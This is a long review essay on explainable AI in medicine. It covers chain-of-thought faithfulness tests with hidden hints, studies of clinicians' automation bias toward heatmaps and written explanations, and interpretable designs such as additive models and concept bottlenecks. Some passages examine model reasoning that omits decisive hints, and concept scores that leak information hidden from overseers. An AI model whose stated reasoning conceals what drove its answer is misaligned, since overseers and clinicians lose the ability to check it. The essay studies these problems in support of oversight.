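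Another approach is to tie each written step to a marked region of the image. *S-Chain* (2025) found that highlighting the relevant regions made a medical model's reasoning match the visual evidence better. This does not prove that the model used the reasoning, and *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) notes that *S-Chain* did not test whether the answer depended on the written steps.

*Position, Not Provenance* also identifies a way such tests can err in the opposite direction. When researchers insert altered reasoning and the answer changes, the model may just be following the text it was given, as it might follow a user's hint. An experiment that doesn't control for this could overstate how much a model normally relies on its own reasoning.

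### Does an unmentioned hint make the reasoning unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not an explanation unless someone has verified it. They define a faithful account as one that includes all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer, though it can leave out minor details of the computation. Reasoning that omits a decisive hint fails this standard, even if the rest is sensible.

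They also argue that researchers rely too readily on a model's written reasoning. They used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and checked the results by hand for medicine and other high-stakes fields. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 made claims that hold only if the written reasoning reflects the model's computation.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that these conclusions rest too heavily on hints. A model computes along many paths at once, so any short text must leave things out. In their view, an unmentioned hint may show that the written reasoning is incomplete without showing that it is false.

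Researchers repeated the usual test on three small models, adding hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" to general-knowledge and science questions. In at least 80% of the cases where a model switched to the suggested answer, its reasoning did not mention the hint. The researchers then replaced that reasoning with dots. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of these cases, and in one setting it changed in 60%. Where the answer changed, the model had depended on reasoning that the hint test classed as unfaithful.

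Zaman and Srivastava next generated many responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k responses mentioned the hint. For one model given the professor hint, this chance rose to nearly 90% with 16 responses. They take the rise as a sign that the models were leaving the hint out for brevity.

This is the weakest part of their case, because the chance of at least one mention rises with k whenever mentions are possible at all. If a model mentions the hint in 13% of its responses, the chance for 16 responses is

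1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

A clinician normally reads one response, and that response would omit the hint 87% of the time. The small models rarely mentioned hints hidden in the question's formatting, no matter how many responses the researchers generated.

Their strongest evidence comes from mediation analysis, which separates the effect that a hint has through the written reasoning from its direct effect on the answer. The researchers combined questions with and without the hint with reasoning that the model had written in either condition. An invented example gives the probability of the suggested answer:

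| | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Question without the hint | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Question with the hint | 0.30 | – |

Adding the hint to the question but keeping the reasoning written without it raises the probability by 0.20, which is the direct effect. Keeping the original question but inserting the reasoning written with the hint raises it by 0.35, which is the indirect effect, although that reasoning never mentions the hint.

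With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero in every combination of small model and task, so the written reasoning helped to produce the answer and was not purely after-the-fact rationalisation. When the hint appeared in the question's metadata, the direct effect was generally larger, which fits rationalisation better. The software used to detect whether a response mentioned the hint was often wrong, although two of the other tests gave the same results on a stricter set of responses that contained none of the hint's words. The experiment also included no questions from medical exams.

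Barez and colleagues disagree with Zaman and Srivastava partly over whether written reasoning that leaves out a decisive factor can still count as faithful. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, and Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all written reasoning is faithful.

The omission matters to a clinician whichever word is right. Suppose a referral letter suggests a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, and the model's reasoning then emphasises every finding that fits one. That reasoning may well have helped to produce the answer, but the clinician could mistake a case built around the letter's suggestion for an independent second opinion.

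Some researchers defend written reasoning as useful because a doctor can check it, even if the model reached the diagnosis another way. For example, a model might recognise a case because it resembles one in its training data, then justify the diagnosis with textbook knowledge. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this use but warn that such justifications can hide systematic errors. A sound argument supports the diagnosis in this patient but does not show that the model will be right about the next one. Whether such text improves doctors' decisions is a separate question.

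### Newer models and real records

The medical studies all tested models that their developers have since replaced, and larger models trained to reason may behave differently. Written reasoning may also affect the answer more on harder problems, because a model that cannot reach the answer in a single pass has to use its written steps. The 2025 results for DeepSeek-R1 suggest that training can make models disclose more about how they reach their answers, but they do not establish how today's models explain a diagnosis.

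Developers publish little that would settle this question. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different methods, and Google DeepMind does not report such tests systematically in its safety framework reports. Outsiders can run a single test on many models, as Mayne and colleagues did with 18 leading ones.

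Researchers have also rarely tested faithfulness on real medical records. In their October 2026 review, Jiang and colleagues found that faithfulness was the least developed part of evaluating clinical reasoning. They identified only one clinical study that removed evidence to test its effect, and it used multiple-choice questions. A patient's record can run to hundreds of pages, and a later entry may overturn an earlier one. If a biopsy rules out a cancer that an earlier scan suggested, a model could cite the biopsy while its answer still depended on the scan. Researchers could test this by reversing the biopsy result, which should change both the diagnosis and the reasons given for it.

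## Do explanations help clinicians catch a model's mistakes?

A clinician who can see why a model reached a diagnosis should be able to reject the diagnosis when the reasons are bad. This is the main safety argument for showing explanations, and regulators have called for them partly to limit harm from models' errors. For this purpose, explanations would not have to be faithful to the model's reasoning, as long as they looked different when the model was wrong, as in the system Jacovi and Goldberg imagined.

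Researchers can test the argument by giving clinicians some wrong outputs, with and without explanations, and comparing how often the clinicians accept the wrong outputs.

### Automation bias and convincing reasons

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a failure to look for, or take seriously, evidence against an answer accepted from a machine. A doctor who sees a model's diagnosis of pneumonia beside an X-ray may look for a shadow, find a faint one, and never consider heart failure.

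A stated reason can strengthen this tendency by supplying evidence that the doctor would otherwise have had to find. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that when a text mentions a mole's irregular border, the reader may start to see an ambiguous edge as irregular. Fluent text is also easier to absorb than a heatmap. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns that a persuasive explanation may increase trust without helping clinicians tell right outputs from wrong ones.

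A convincing reason can be nearly worthless as a check, as an invented example shows. A model diagnoses 100 patients and is right about 80. It gives convincing reasons for 72 of the 80 right diagnoses and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. A diagnosis with a convincing reason therefore has a 72/88, or 82%, chance of being right, compared with 80% before the clinician reads the reason. A clinician whose confidence rises much more than this has been misled. Explanations can expose errors only if they are clearly worse when the model is wrong and clinicians notice the difference.

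### Heatmaps beside a biased model

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues reported a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants reviewed the symptoms, test results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each participant was due to see two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions, including three from a model the researchers had made systematically biased. About half the participants also saw heatmaps with the predictions.

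Accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The table shows how far it moved from that level, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The harm from the biased model was almost four times as large as the benefit from the standard model. Heatmaps reduced that harm by 2.3 points, but the reduction was not statistically significant (95% CI −2.7 to 7.2). Heatmaps may have undone more than half of the harm or made it slightly worse, so the study does not prove that they are useless. Even with heatmaps, though, clinicians did much worse with the biased model than with no model.

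Later evidence on heatmaps is similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models. In one of the better studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a model's prediction, then with a SmoothGrad heatmap as well. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes surgeons made to their decisions because of it were for the worse.

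The apparent benefit of the heatmap depends on the comparison group. The heatmap condition scored 6 points higher than unaided reading, but the prediction alone accounted for 5.2 of those points. Ud Din and colleagues still count this trial among the 23 of 34 studies that found a positive effect on diagnosis, so their total mixes the benefit of explanations with the benefit of having a model at all.

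Ud Din and colleagues also describe a larger experiment, in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Heatmaps, with or without numerical scores, did not make them less likely to rely on incorrect suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so a faulty heatmap method cannot account for the result.

### Written reasons for lay people and family doctors

Xu and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation on people with very different levels of knowledge. In their first experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The researchers chose the photographs so that a classifier was right about ten and wrong about two. Participants saw the classifier's prediction and confidence score, either alone or with a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images that had the same diagnosis, or a written explanation.

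GPT-4V, a separate vision-language model, generated the explanations after being given the classifier's prediction. They could therefore be plausible, but could not be expected to report what the classifier had used. In one case the classifier mistook an unusual harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation supported the mistake with a textbook sign of melanoma: "The shape of one half does not match the other half".

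AI support raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The gain depended on whether the classifier was right (changes are in percentage points):

| Participants saw | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

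Displays that helped clinicians more when the classifier was right also harmed their performance more when it was wrong. The differences in the last column were not significant, but when the classifier was wrong, written explanations did significantly more harm than the prediction alone. Their overall results were better only because the classifier was usually right.

The break-even point follows from the table. Compared with the bare prediction, a written explanation adds 4.8 points when the classifier is right and costs 6.5 when it is wrong. If p is the share of images the classifier gets right, the two balance when

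4.8 · p = 6.5 · (1 − p)

which gives p ≈ 0.58. If the effects stayed the same, written explanations would improve overall accuracy with any classifier that was right more than 58% of the time, even though people would catch fewer of its mistakes. Higher accuracy with explanations is therefore not evidence that people are checking the model.

Participants also seem to have paid little attention to the quality of the text. Three dermatologists rated all the explanations. When the classifier was right, written explanations helped more than heatmaps or similar images, and the advantage was clearest among explanations the dermatologists had rated as poor. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a possible consequence for doctors, who may have to diagnose a patient and also talk the patient out of a chatbot's wrong answer.

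In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task: naming up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin photographs. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. AI support raised this by an average of 21.5 percentage points. The prediction alone added the most (25.8 points) and written explanations the least (17.7), but the difference was not significant. When the classifier was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any display.

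Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted the classifier's errors. That may be partly true, but physicians who diagnose about one image in nine correctly have few correct answers that a wrong prediction could change. If a wrong prediction led a physician to replace one wrong diagnosis with another, accuracy would stay the same and the physician would appear to have resisted the error.

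A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more informative. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they were right only on images that the classifier also got right, and a larger share of students than physicians were deferential. Expertise seems to help, but the measure is flawed because someone who knows little dermatology will probably fail on the images the classifier got wrong even without following its advice. This flaw also weakens the study's finding that deferential participants had performed worse before they saw any AI advice.

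One clear benefit of written explanations was that the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI), even when the classifier was wrong. A physician who is less sure of a wrong diagnosis may order another test or ask a specialist, and a count of correct answers doesn't measure this.

These figures come from the December 2025 preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. According to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the published version shows the same pattern, in which lay people deferred most to written explanations and clinicians did best with the prediction alone.

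### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

The strongest result in favour of written explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and asked for a diagnosis in their own words. One group had no support. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

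| Support | Gain over no support | GPT-4's own accuracy | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 5.0 points (not significant) | 75% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 2.5 points (not significant) | 65% (first on the list) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 80% | 30% |

Where the last column gives a range, the figure depended on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. Step-by-step reasoning beat the single diagnosis by 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). This advantage was no longer significant at the 5% level after the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics.

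Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made it right more often, on 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15, so the groups did not receive equally good advice. If the two versions otherwise made the same mistakes, the extra correct case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the explanation format from the correctness of GPT-4's output in two ways, and the results conflict. In a regression that controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still raised the odds of a right answer by about two-thirds compared with a single diagnosis. They then analysed only the cases where GPT-4's output was equally correct in all three formats. Accuracy was 89.6% with a single diagnosis, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with a list of five diagnoses, and the reasoning had no significant effect.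 Dropping cases makes a real effect harder to detect, and the researchers point out that support mattered more in the dropped cases. But the list had been the least helpful format overall and had slightly the highest accuracy in this subset, so much of its earlier disadvantage may have come from the quality of the advice.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed 30% of wrong diagnoses, about the same as those who saw a single diagnosis (last column of the table). This gives little support to the researchers' explanation that the reasoning helped because radiologists could spot flaws in it. It seems to have helped mainly by leading them to accept correct advice more often, in 91–94% of cases compared with 81–90% for a single diagnosis. These comparisons are rough because GPT-4 was wrong about only four or five cases in each of these groups. GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than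 any group of radiologists, so anything that made them follow it more often would probably have raised their scores.

The list of five diagnoses produced by far the most automation bias. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so readers stop considering diagnoses that are not on it. This is awkward for designers, because a list of alternatives resembles the differential diagnosis that doctors learn to make so that they don't settle on one answer too early.

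### Good explanations of bad advice

An explanation can be accurate about the patient and still support the wrong diagnosis. A text might correctly describe a hazy area at the base of the left lung and conclude that it is pneumonia, when part of the lung has collapsed. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, studied what happens in such cases. Three radiologists rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained, which is a different matter from whether it was faithful to the model. The researchers then distinguished four situations:

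| | Model wrong | Model right |
|---|---|---|
| Poor explanation | Reveals the error | Casts doubt on a correct answer |
| Good explanation | Misleads | Convinces |

In one study, 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists judged 80 X-rays each. A model suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 images with the suggestion alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap as well, 20 with a written explanation as well, and 20 with both the heatmap and the written explanation.

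Averaged over all images, the four displays made no significant difference to accuracy, because their effects in different cases cancelled out. When the model was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with a text explanation than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. When the model was wrong but the text was relatively good, they were 10.1% more likely to agree with the wrong suggestion than with no explanation. When the model was right but the explanation was poor, text gave the best results, because participants tended to agree with the model's suggestion anyway.

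Heatmaps made people better at telling good advice from bad, but only when the heatmap's quality matched that of the advice. When it did not, accuracy was 4.9 points lower than with no explanation. Text and heatmap together worked best when explanation and advice were both good or both bad, with accuracy 6.3 points higher than with no explanation. Participants may have become suspicious when the text described something that the heatmap did not mark.

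The misleading cases may be rarer in practice than in this experiment. The researchers chose images so that good and poor explanations were about equally common. Without that selection, the model's explanations were usually much worse when its advice was wrong, which favours showing them. This link could weaken if language models get better at describing images and at fitting the description to whatever diagnosis they have given.

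The participants' preferences did not match their results. On average, they ranked written explanations first and heatmaps last. They also judged the model to be 17% less accurate with heatmaps than with text, although the same classifier had produced every suggestion.

### What clinicians look at and what they approve of

Asking clinicians whether an explanation was useful is a poor way to learn whether they used it. Nagendran and colleagues fitted 19 intensive-care doctors with eye-tracking glasses in a simulated hospital room, with a mannequin as the patient. The doctors chose doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A screen then showed an invented AI recommendation, either safe or unsafe, and four explanations of it, after which the doctors could keep or change their doses.

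The doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (brief pauses of the gaze) compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the difference came from looking at the recommendation itself. Each explanation averaged 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that was not significant. The doctors evidently noticed that something was wrong, but there is no clear sign that they used the explanations to find out what. The study was too small to rule out that they did, and because all four explanations appeared together, it could not test any of them alone.

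For noradrenaline, the final doses were much further from the unsafe recommendations than from the safe ones, so the doctors seem to have rejected at least some of the unsafe advice. For fluid, the distances were about the same. The doctors could have followed more of the unsafe advice for fluid, or that advice could have been closer to an ordinary dose. Afterwards the doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but a doctor's rating was unrelated to how much they had looked at the explanations.

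For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units about how they judge explanations. The researchers showed them a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. For each patient, two post-hoc methods each listed the three factors that had contributed most to the alert, and the lists differed. In one case, the vital sign that had set off the alarm was at the top of the first list but missing from the second.

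The disagreement did not worry the clinicians much as long as the alert was right. Twelve of the 14 said they trusted a tool more when it agreed with their own thinking, and one senior doctor preferred an explanation because "it fits with my ground truth". Several said they would check the patient after an alert whatever the explanation. But every alert in the interviews was correct, so the study could not show how clinicians would handle a false one with a familiar-looking explanation.

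Clinicians who judge an explanation by how well it fits their own reasoning can catch a model's mistakes only when that reasoning is sound. A clinician who has already recognised heart failure will reject an explanation supporting pneumonia, but would probably have rejected the prediction without an explanation. If the clinician also mistakenly suspects pneumonia, the explanation will seem to confirm it. Clinicians who judge explanations this way could also dismiss useful signals they do not recognise, such as whatever Pierson's network detected in painful knees.

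Studies of explanations have measured clinicians' trust more often than safety. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies. Of the 33 that measured trust, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases that the model had got wrong. Two of the six found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians accepted 86% of predictions even when the researchers had deliberately chosen wrong ones. Most of the 51 studies were small, and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias.

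### Why the studies disagree

Expertise accounts for some of the differences between studies. A lay person may use an explanation to form an opinion, while an experienced doctor can compare it with an opinion already formed. But expertise does not reliably protect clinicians from a model's mistakes. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, a biased model lowered hospital clinicians' accuracy by 11 percentage points, and the 92 radiologists in the heatmap experiment over-relied on wrong suggestions in their own specialty.

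Specialists can also benefit from an explanation. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% with a plain AI prediction and 82.7% with explanations. The comparison is fair because both figures include the AI's help, and the difference was significant. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. A related study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that such explanations raised dermatologists' trust and confidence. Neither higher average accuracy nor higher trust establishes that dermatologists caught more of the AI's mistakes.

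It also matters whether people make a diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's answer. Xu and colleagues had some participants make a diagnosis before they saw the AI's answer, while others saw the answer first and then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was about the same, but seeing the AI's answer first generally increased the share of participants who were right only when the AI was right. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 percentage points, in the group that received written explanations. Among lay people, the average increase was 8.4 points, which was not significant. The researchers recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's.

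Spitzer and colleagues cite research that seems to support the opposite order, in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they arrived before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but did little good afterwards. Both findings can be true because people are easier to influence before they have made up their minds. Early advice therefore does more good when it is right and more harm when it is wrong. Which order is better depends on how often the model is right, how serious its errors are, and whether doctors will revise a diagnosis they have already made. Doctors may not do so even when the model is accurate. Ud Din and colleagues describe a trial of an accurate model in a working emergency department, where 45 doctors received its readings of chest X-rays for COVID-19, with Grad-CAM heatmaps, but did not change their diagnoses.

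Explanations that make clinicians compare alternatives may work better than those that support only one answer. The two studies in the review that found a safety benefit were both designed to counter automation bias. In one, 16 readers saw similar past cases instead of a heatmap, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis, and became more accurate and better at judging when to trust the model. Both studies were small, and similar images did not protect lay people in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. However, those images all had the diagnosis that the classifier had predicted, so people had no alternative to compare it with.

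## Can a clinical model be built so that its reasons are readable?

Most of the explanations in these studies described a black-box model, so even a clinician who read them carefully could have been misled about what the model used. An inherently interpretable model would remove that risk because its computation serves as the explanation. The type of data largely determines whether developers can build one for a given clinical task and how much accuracy they would lose.

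### Why explain a black box at all?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions from the start. A post-hoc explanation is in effect a second, simpler model of the black box. If it matched the black box for every patient, a hospital could use it instead. If it matches for 90% of patients, it is wrong about the black box for one in ten, and a clinician cannot tell whether the current patient is one of them. Staff also have to check two models instead of one.

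A second model that gives the same outputs as the first may still use different features. In Rudin's example from criminal justice, a rule based on race could imitate a model that uses only age and criminal record, because both correlate with race.

The argument applies only to explanations that a person can read, since a complete list of a network's weights matches the network perfectly but doesn't help anyone understand it. It also assumes that an explanation must represent the whole model. An auditor may have only one question, such as whether removing a metal letter changes the output, and can answer it without a second model.

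Rudin calls it a myth that black boxes are necessarily more accurate than readable models, particularly for tabular data, where each feature already has a meaning (such as age or blood pressure). A large gain in accuracy might still justify using a black box, but in a project to predict electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Reading the models exposed faults in the data, and fixing those faults improved the predictions significantly.

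Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect that a model can be both accurate and readable. Many different models often perform almost equally well on a limited dataset, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably readable. This is a conjecture about typical datasets, so developers still have to look for a readable model in each case.

The search can be difficult. One approach looks for the decision tree or list of rules that minimises

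share of training patients misclassified + λ · number of conditions

If λ, the penalty for each condition in the model, is 0.01, the program keeps a condition only if it corrects the classification of at least 1% of patients. This kind of optimisation is computationally hard in the worst case, although specialised programs can solve some practical problems in minutes. Developers also need medical experts to decide what counts as readable. A company may earn little from a model that anyone can copy.

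Rudin therefore suggests a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require developers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

The standard example of what a readable model can reveal comes from a US project in the mid-1990s that aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weighted score for each feature.

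Another program, which learned readable rules from the data, found that a history of asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the researchers asked doctors about the rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that these patients died less often than others with pneumonia.

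A model that followed this rule could have led hospitals to send home patients like those who had survived because they were treated intensively. Testing it on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the danger, because those patients had received the same care.

The team assumed the neural networks had learned the pattern too. It could have corrected this, for example by removing asthma from the data and retraining, but it had no way to find out what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received extra care, a network might wrongly treat pregnancy as protective. The team therefore chose logistic regression, although it was less accurate.

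In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate learned curve for each feature. Their version also included some pairs of features:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability of death, β₀ sets the baseline, and fⱼ is the curve for feature j. A doctor can see from the age curve how many points each age adds or subtracts. The terms for pairs, such as age and cancer, appear as coloured grids. The researchers used data on 14,199 patients, 11% of whom had died. The model had 56 terms, 46 for single features and 10 for pairs.

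The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, but this time the researchers could see it and change it. In an invented example, the baseline is −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%, and a patient's other features add 0.7 points:

| Asthma term | Total score | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5, as learned | −2.0 | 12% |
| 0, after removal | −1.5 | 18% |
| +0.5, redrawn using medical knowledge | −1.0 | 27% |

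The edit leaves every other curve unchanged. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining would be less reliable, because the model could learn part of the same pattern from related features such as wheezing. It may already have done so from some of them. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The researchers on the original project had not noticed either pattern.

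The model showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but doctors had to explain why. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the curves as causal effects. For example, predicted risk jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. The first jump might reflect retirement or a change of insurance, and the second might reflect how doctors treat very old patients, or chance. As with other explanations, doctors may also fail to notice when a plausible curve is wrong.

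Size also limits readability. The researchers' second additive model, built to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000 terms. Nobody would check them all, so the researchers ranked them by how much each contributed to an individual patient's risk.

### From image to findings to diagnosis

An additive model needs features that mean something on their own, and a single pixel does not. A concept bottleneck model deals with this by first using a network to convert the image into scores for clinical findings, called concepts. A second model then makes the diagnosis from those scores alone.

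Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used this design to grade osteoarthritis on knee X-rays. The ten concepts included bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The model's typical error (root mean square) was 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. One version matched the standard network with about a quarter of the training data.

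A doctor can also correct the model. If it mistakes an artefact for a bone spur, a radiologist who notices can change that score and see the new grade. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten concept scores with the recorded values, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. This was a simulation, and a doctor would sometimes make a wrong correction.

Knee grading suits the design because radiologists use these findings to assign the grade. Bottlenecks did less well at identifying bird species from features such as wing colour. The best bottleneck model was wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the standard network. The list of concepts also limits what a model can discover. A model limited to the findings behind the standard knee grade would probably miss much of what Pierson's network detected about pain.

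In most of these models the second step treats findings as clues to a disease, although in reality the disease causes the findings. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, built the causal direction into their model. A radiologist specified which of 11 findings each disease can produce, and how strongly the two are linked. The probability that finding k appears is

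P(finding k) = 1 − (1 − λₖ) · Π (1 − ηⱼₖ)

The product runs over the diseases the patient has. ηⱼₖ is the chance that disease j produces the finding, and λₖ is the chance that it appears for some other reason. Suppose pneumonia has a 50% chance of producing a hazy area on the X-ray, heart failure has a 30% chance, and anything else has a 10% chance. The hazy area would then appear in 55% of patients with pneumonia alone and 69% of patients with both diseases. The model uses Bayes' theorem to infer the diseases from the findings, much as a clinician asks which diagnosis would account for what the X-ray shows.

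The model's average AUC was 0.797. It fell to 0.763 when the program learned the links from data without the radiologist's restrictions, and a black-box network trained directly on the diagnoses scored 0.683. That network was a weak baseline because it was a single older design. The researchers also extracted the findings and the diagnoses from the same written reports, which may have made the findings unusually good predictors of the diagnoses.

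Using reports avoided the main expense of concept bottlenecks, which is paying radiologists to label every finding in thousands of images. But a radiologist may leave out a finding that seems unimportant, and the software will then record it as absent.

Only the second step of a concept bottleneck, from findings to diagnosis, is readable. The network that scores the findings is still a black box, and it could report consolidation because it recognised the metal letter a hospital places in its X-rays. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a model that relies on such correlations can still score concepts accurately in testing.

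### Concept scores that carry extra information

A concept score can also contain information unrelated to the concept. Suppose a network gives a bone spur a score of 0.71 in X-rays from one hospital and 0.74 in X-rays from another. A radiologist would read both as "probably a bone spur", but the second step could use the difference to identify the hospital. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) calls this information leakage and explains that it hides part of the model's reasoning from the people overseeing it.

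Training both steps together encourages leakage, because the loss rewards any information that improves the diagnosis:

L = L(diagnosis) + λ · Σ L(concepts)

When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for the knee X-rays, the scores differed so much from the true findings that correcting them, as a doctor might, made the model's grades slightly less accurate.

Training the concept network first does not solve the problem. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that the scores still contained much more information than the concepts themselves, even when the concepts were irrelevant to the task. Checking the scores against radiologists' findings would not reveal this leakage, because accurate scores can leak too (*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, 2025). *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026)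 takes a more favourable view of leakage but agrees that accurate scores do not guarantee an effective bottleneck.

A better test is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain the model. The labels then carry no information about the images, so a model that relies on what the concepts mean should do no better than guessing. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used this test on everyday photographs. One existing method leaked strongly because its last step used continuous scores, while the paper's own model showed no sign of leakage.

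Developers can reduce leakage by passing on only a yes or no for each concept, an approach that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. This discards degrees of severity and uncertainty that might help with the diagnosis. Developers can also train the second step on the true findings instead of the network's scores. In the knee study, this version had a slightly higher error without corrections (0.435) but the lowest error once all ten findings were corrected, so it might suit a clinic where doctors check the findings.

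### This region resembles that case

A prototype network compares parts of a new image with stored parts of training images, called prototypes. In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) built one for masses on mammograms. It first classifies the edge of the mass as sharply defined, indistinct or spiculated (with thin spikes radiating outwards, which suggests cancer). It then estimates the chance of cancer from the scores for these three types.

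The network divides the image into a 14 by 14 grid and compares each of the 196 patches with each of 11 prototypes:

s = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

Here d is the squared distance between the network's internal representations of the patch and the prototype, and ε is a tiny constant. The similarity s is large when the two representations are almost identical and close to 0 when they are far apart. The network averages the nine highest similarities for each prototype, then uses a weighted sum of these averages to score each type of edge. A radiologist can see which area matched, which earlier case it matched, and how much the match contributed to the score.

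The network classified the edges of masses about as well as a black-box version, with an AUC of 0.951 compared with 0.947. In predicting cancer, its AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for the black box and 0.91 for radiologists. These tests used 75 to 78 images, too few to establish a difference between the two networks. The researchers excluded 620 of their 1,136 masses, mostly because the edges were obscured, so the results do not cover many of the masses that radiologists see.

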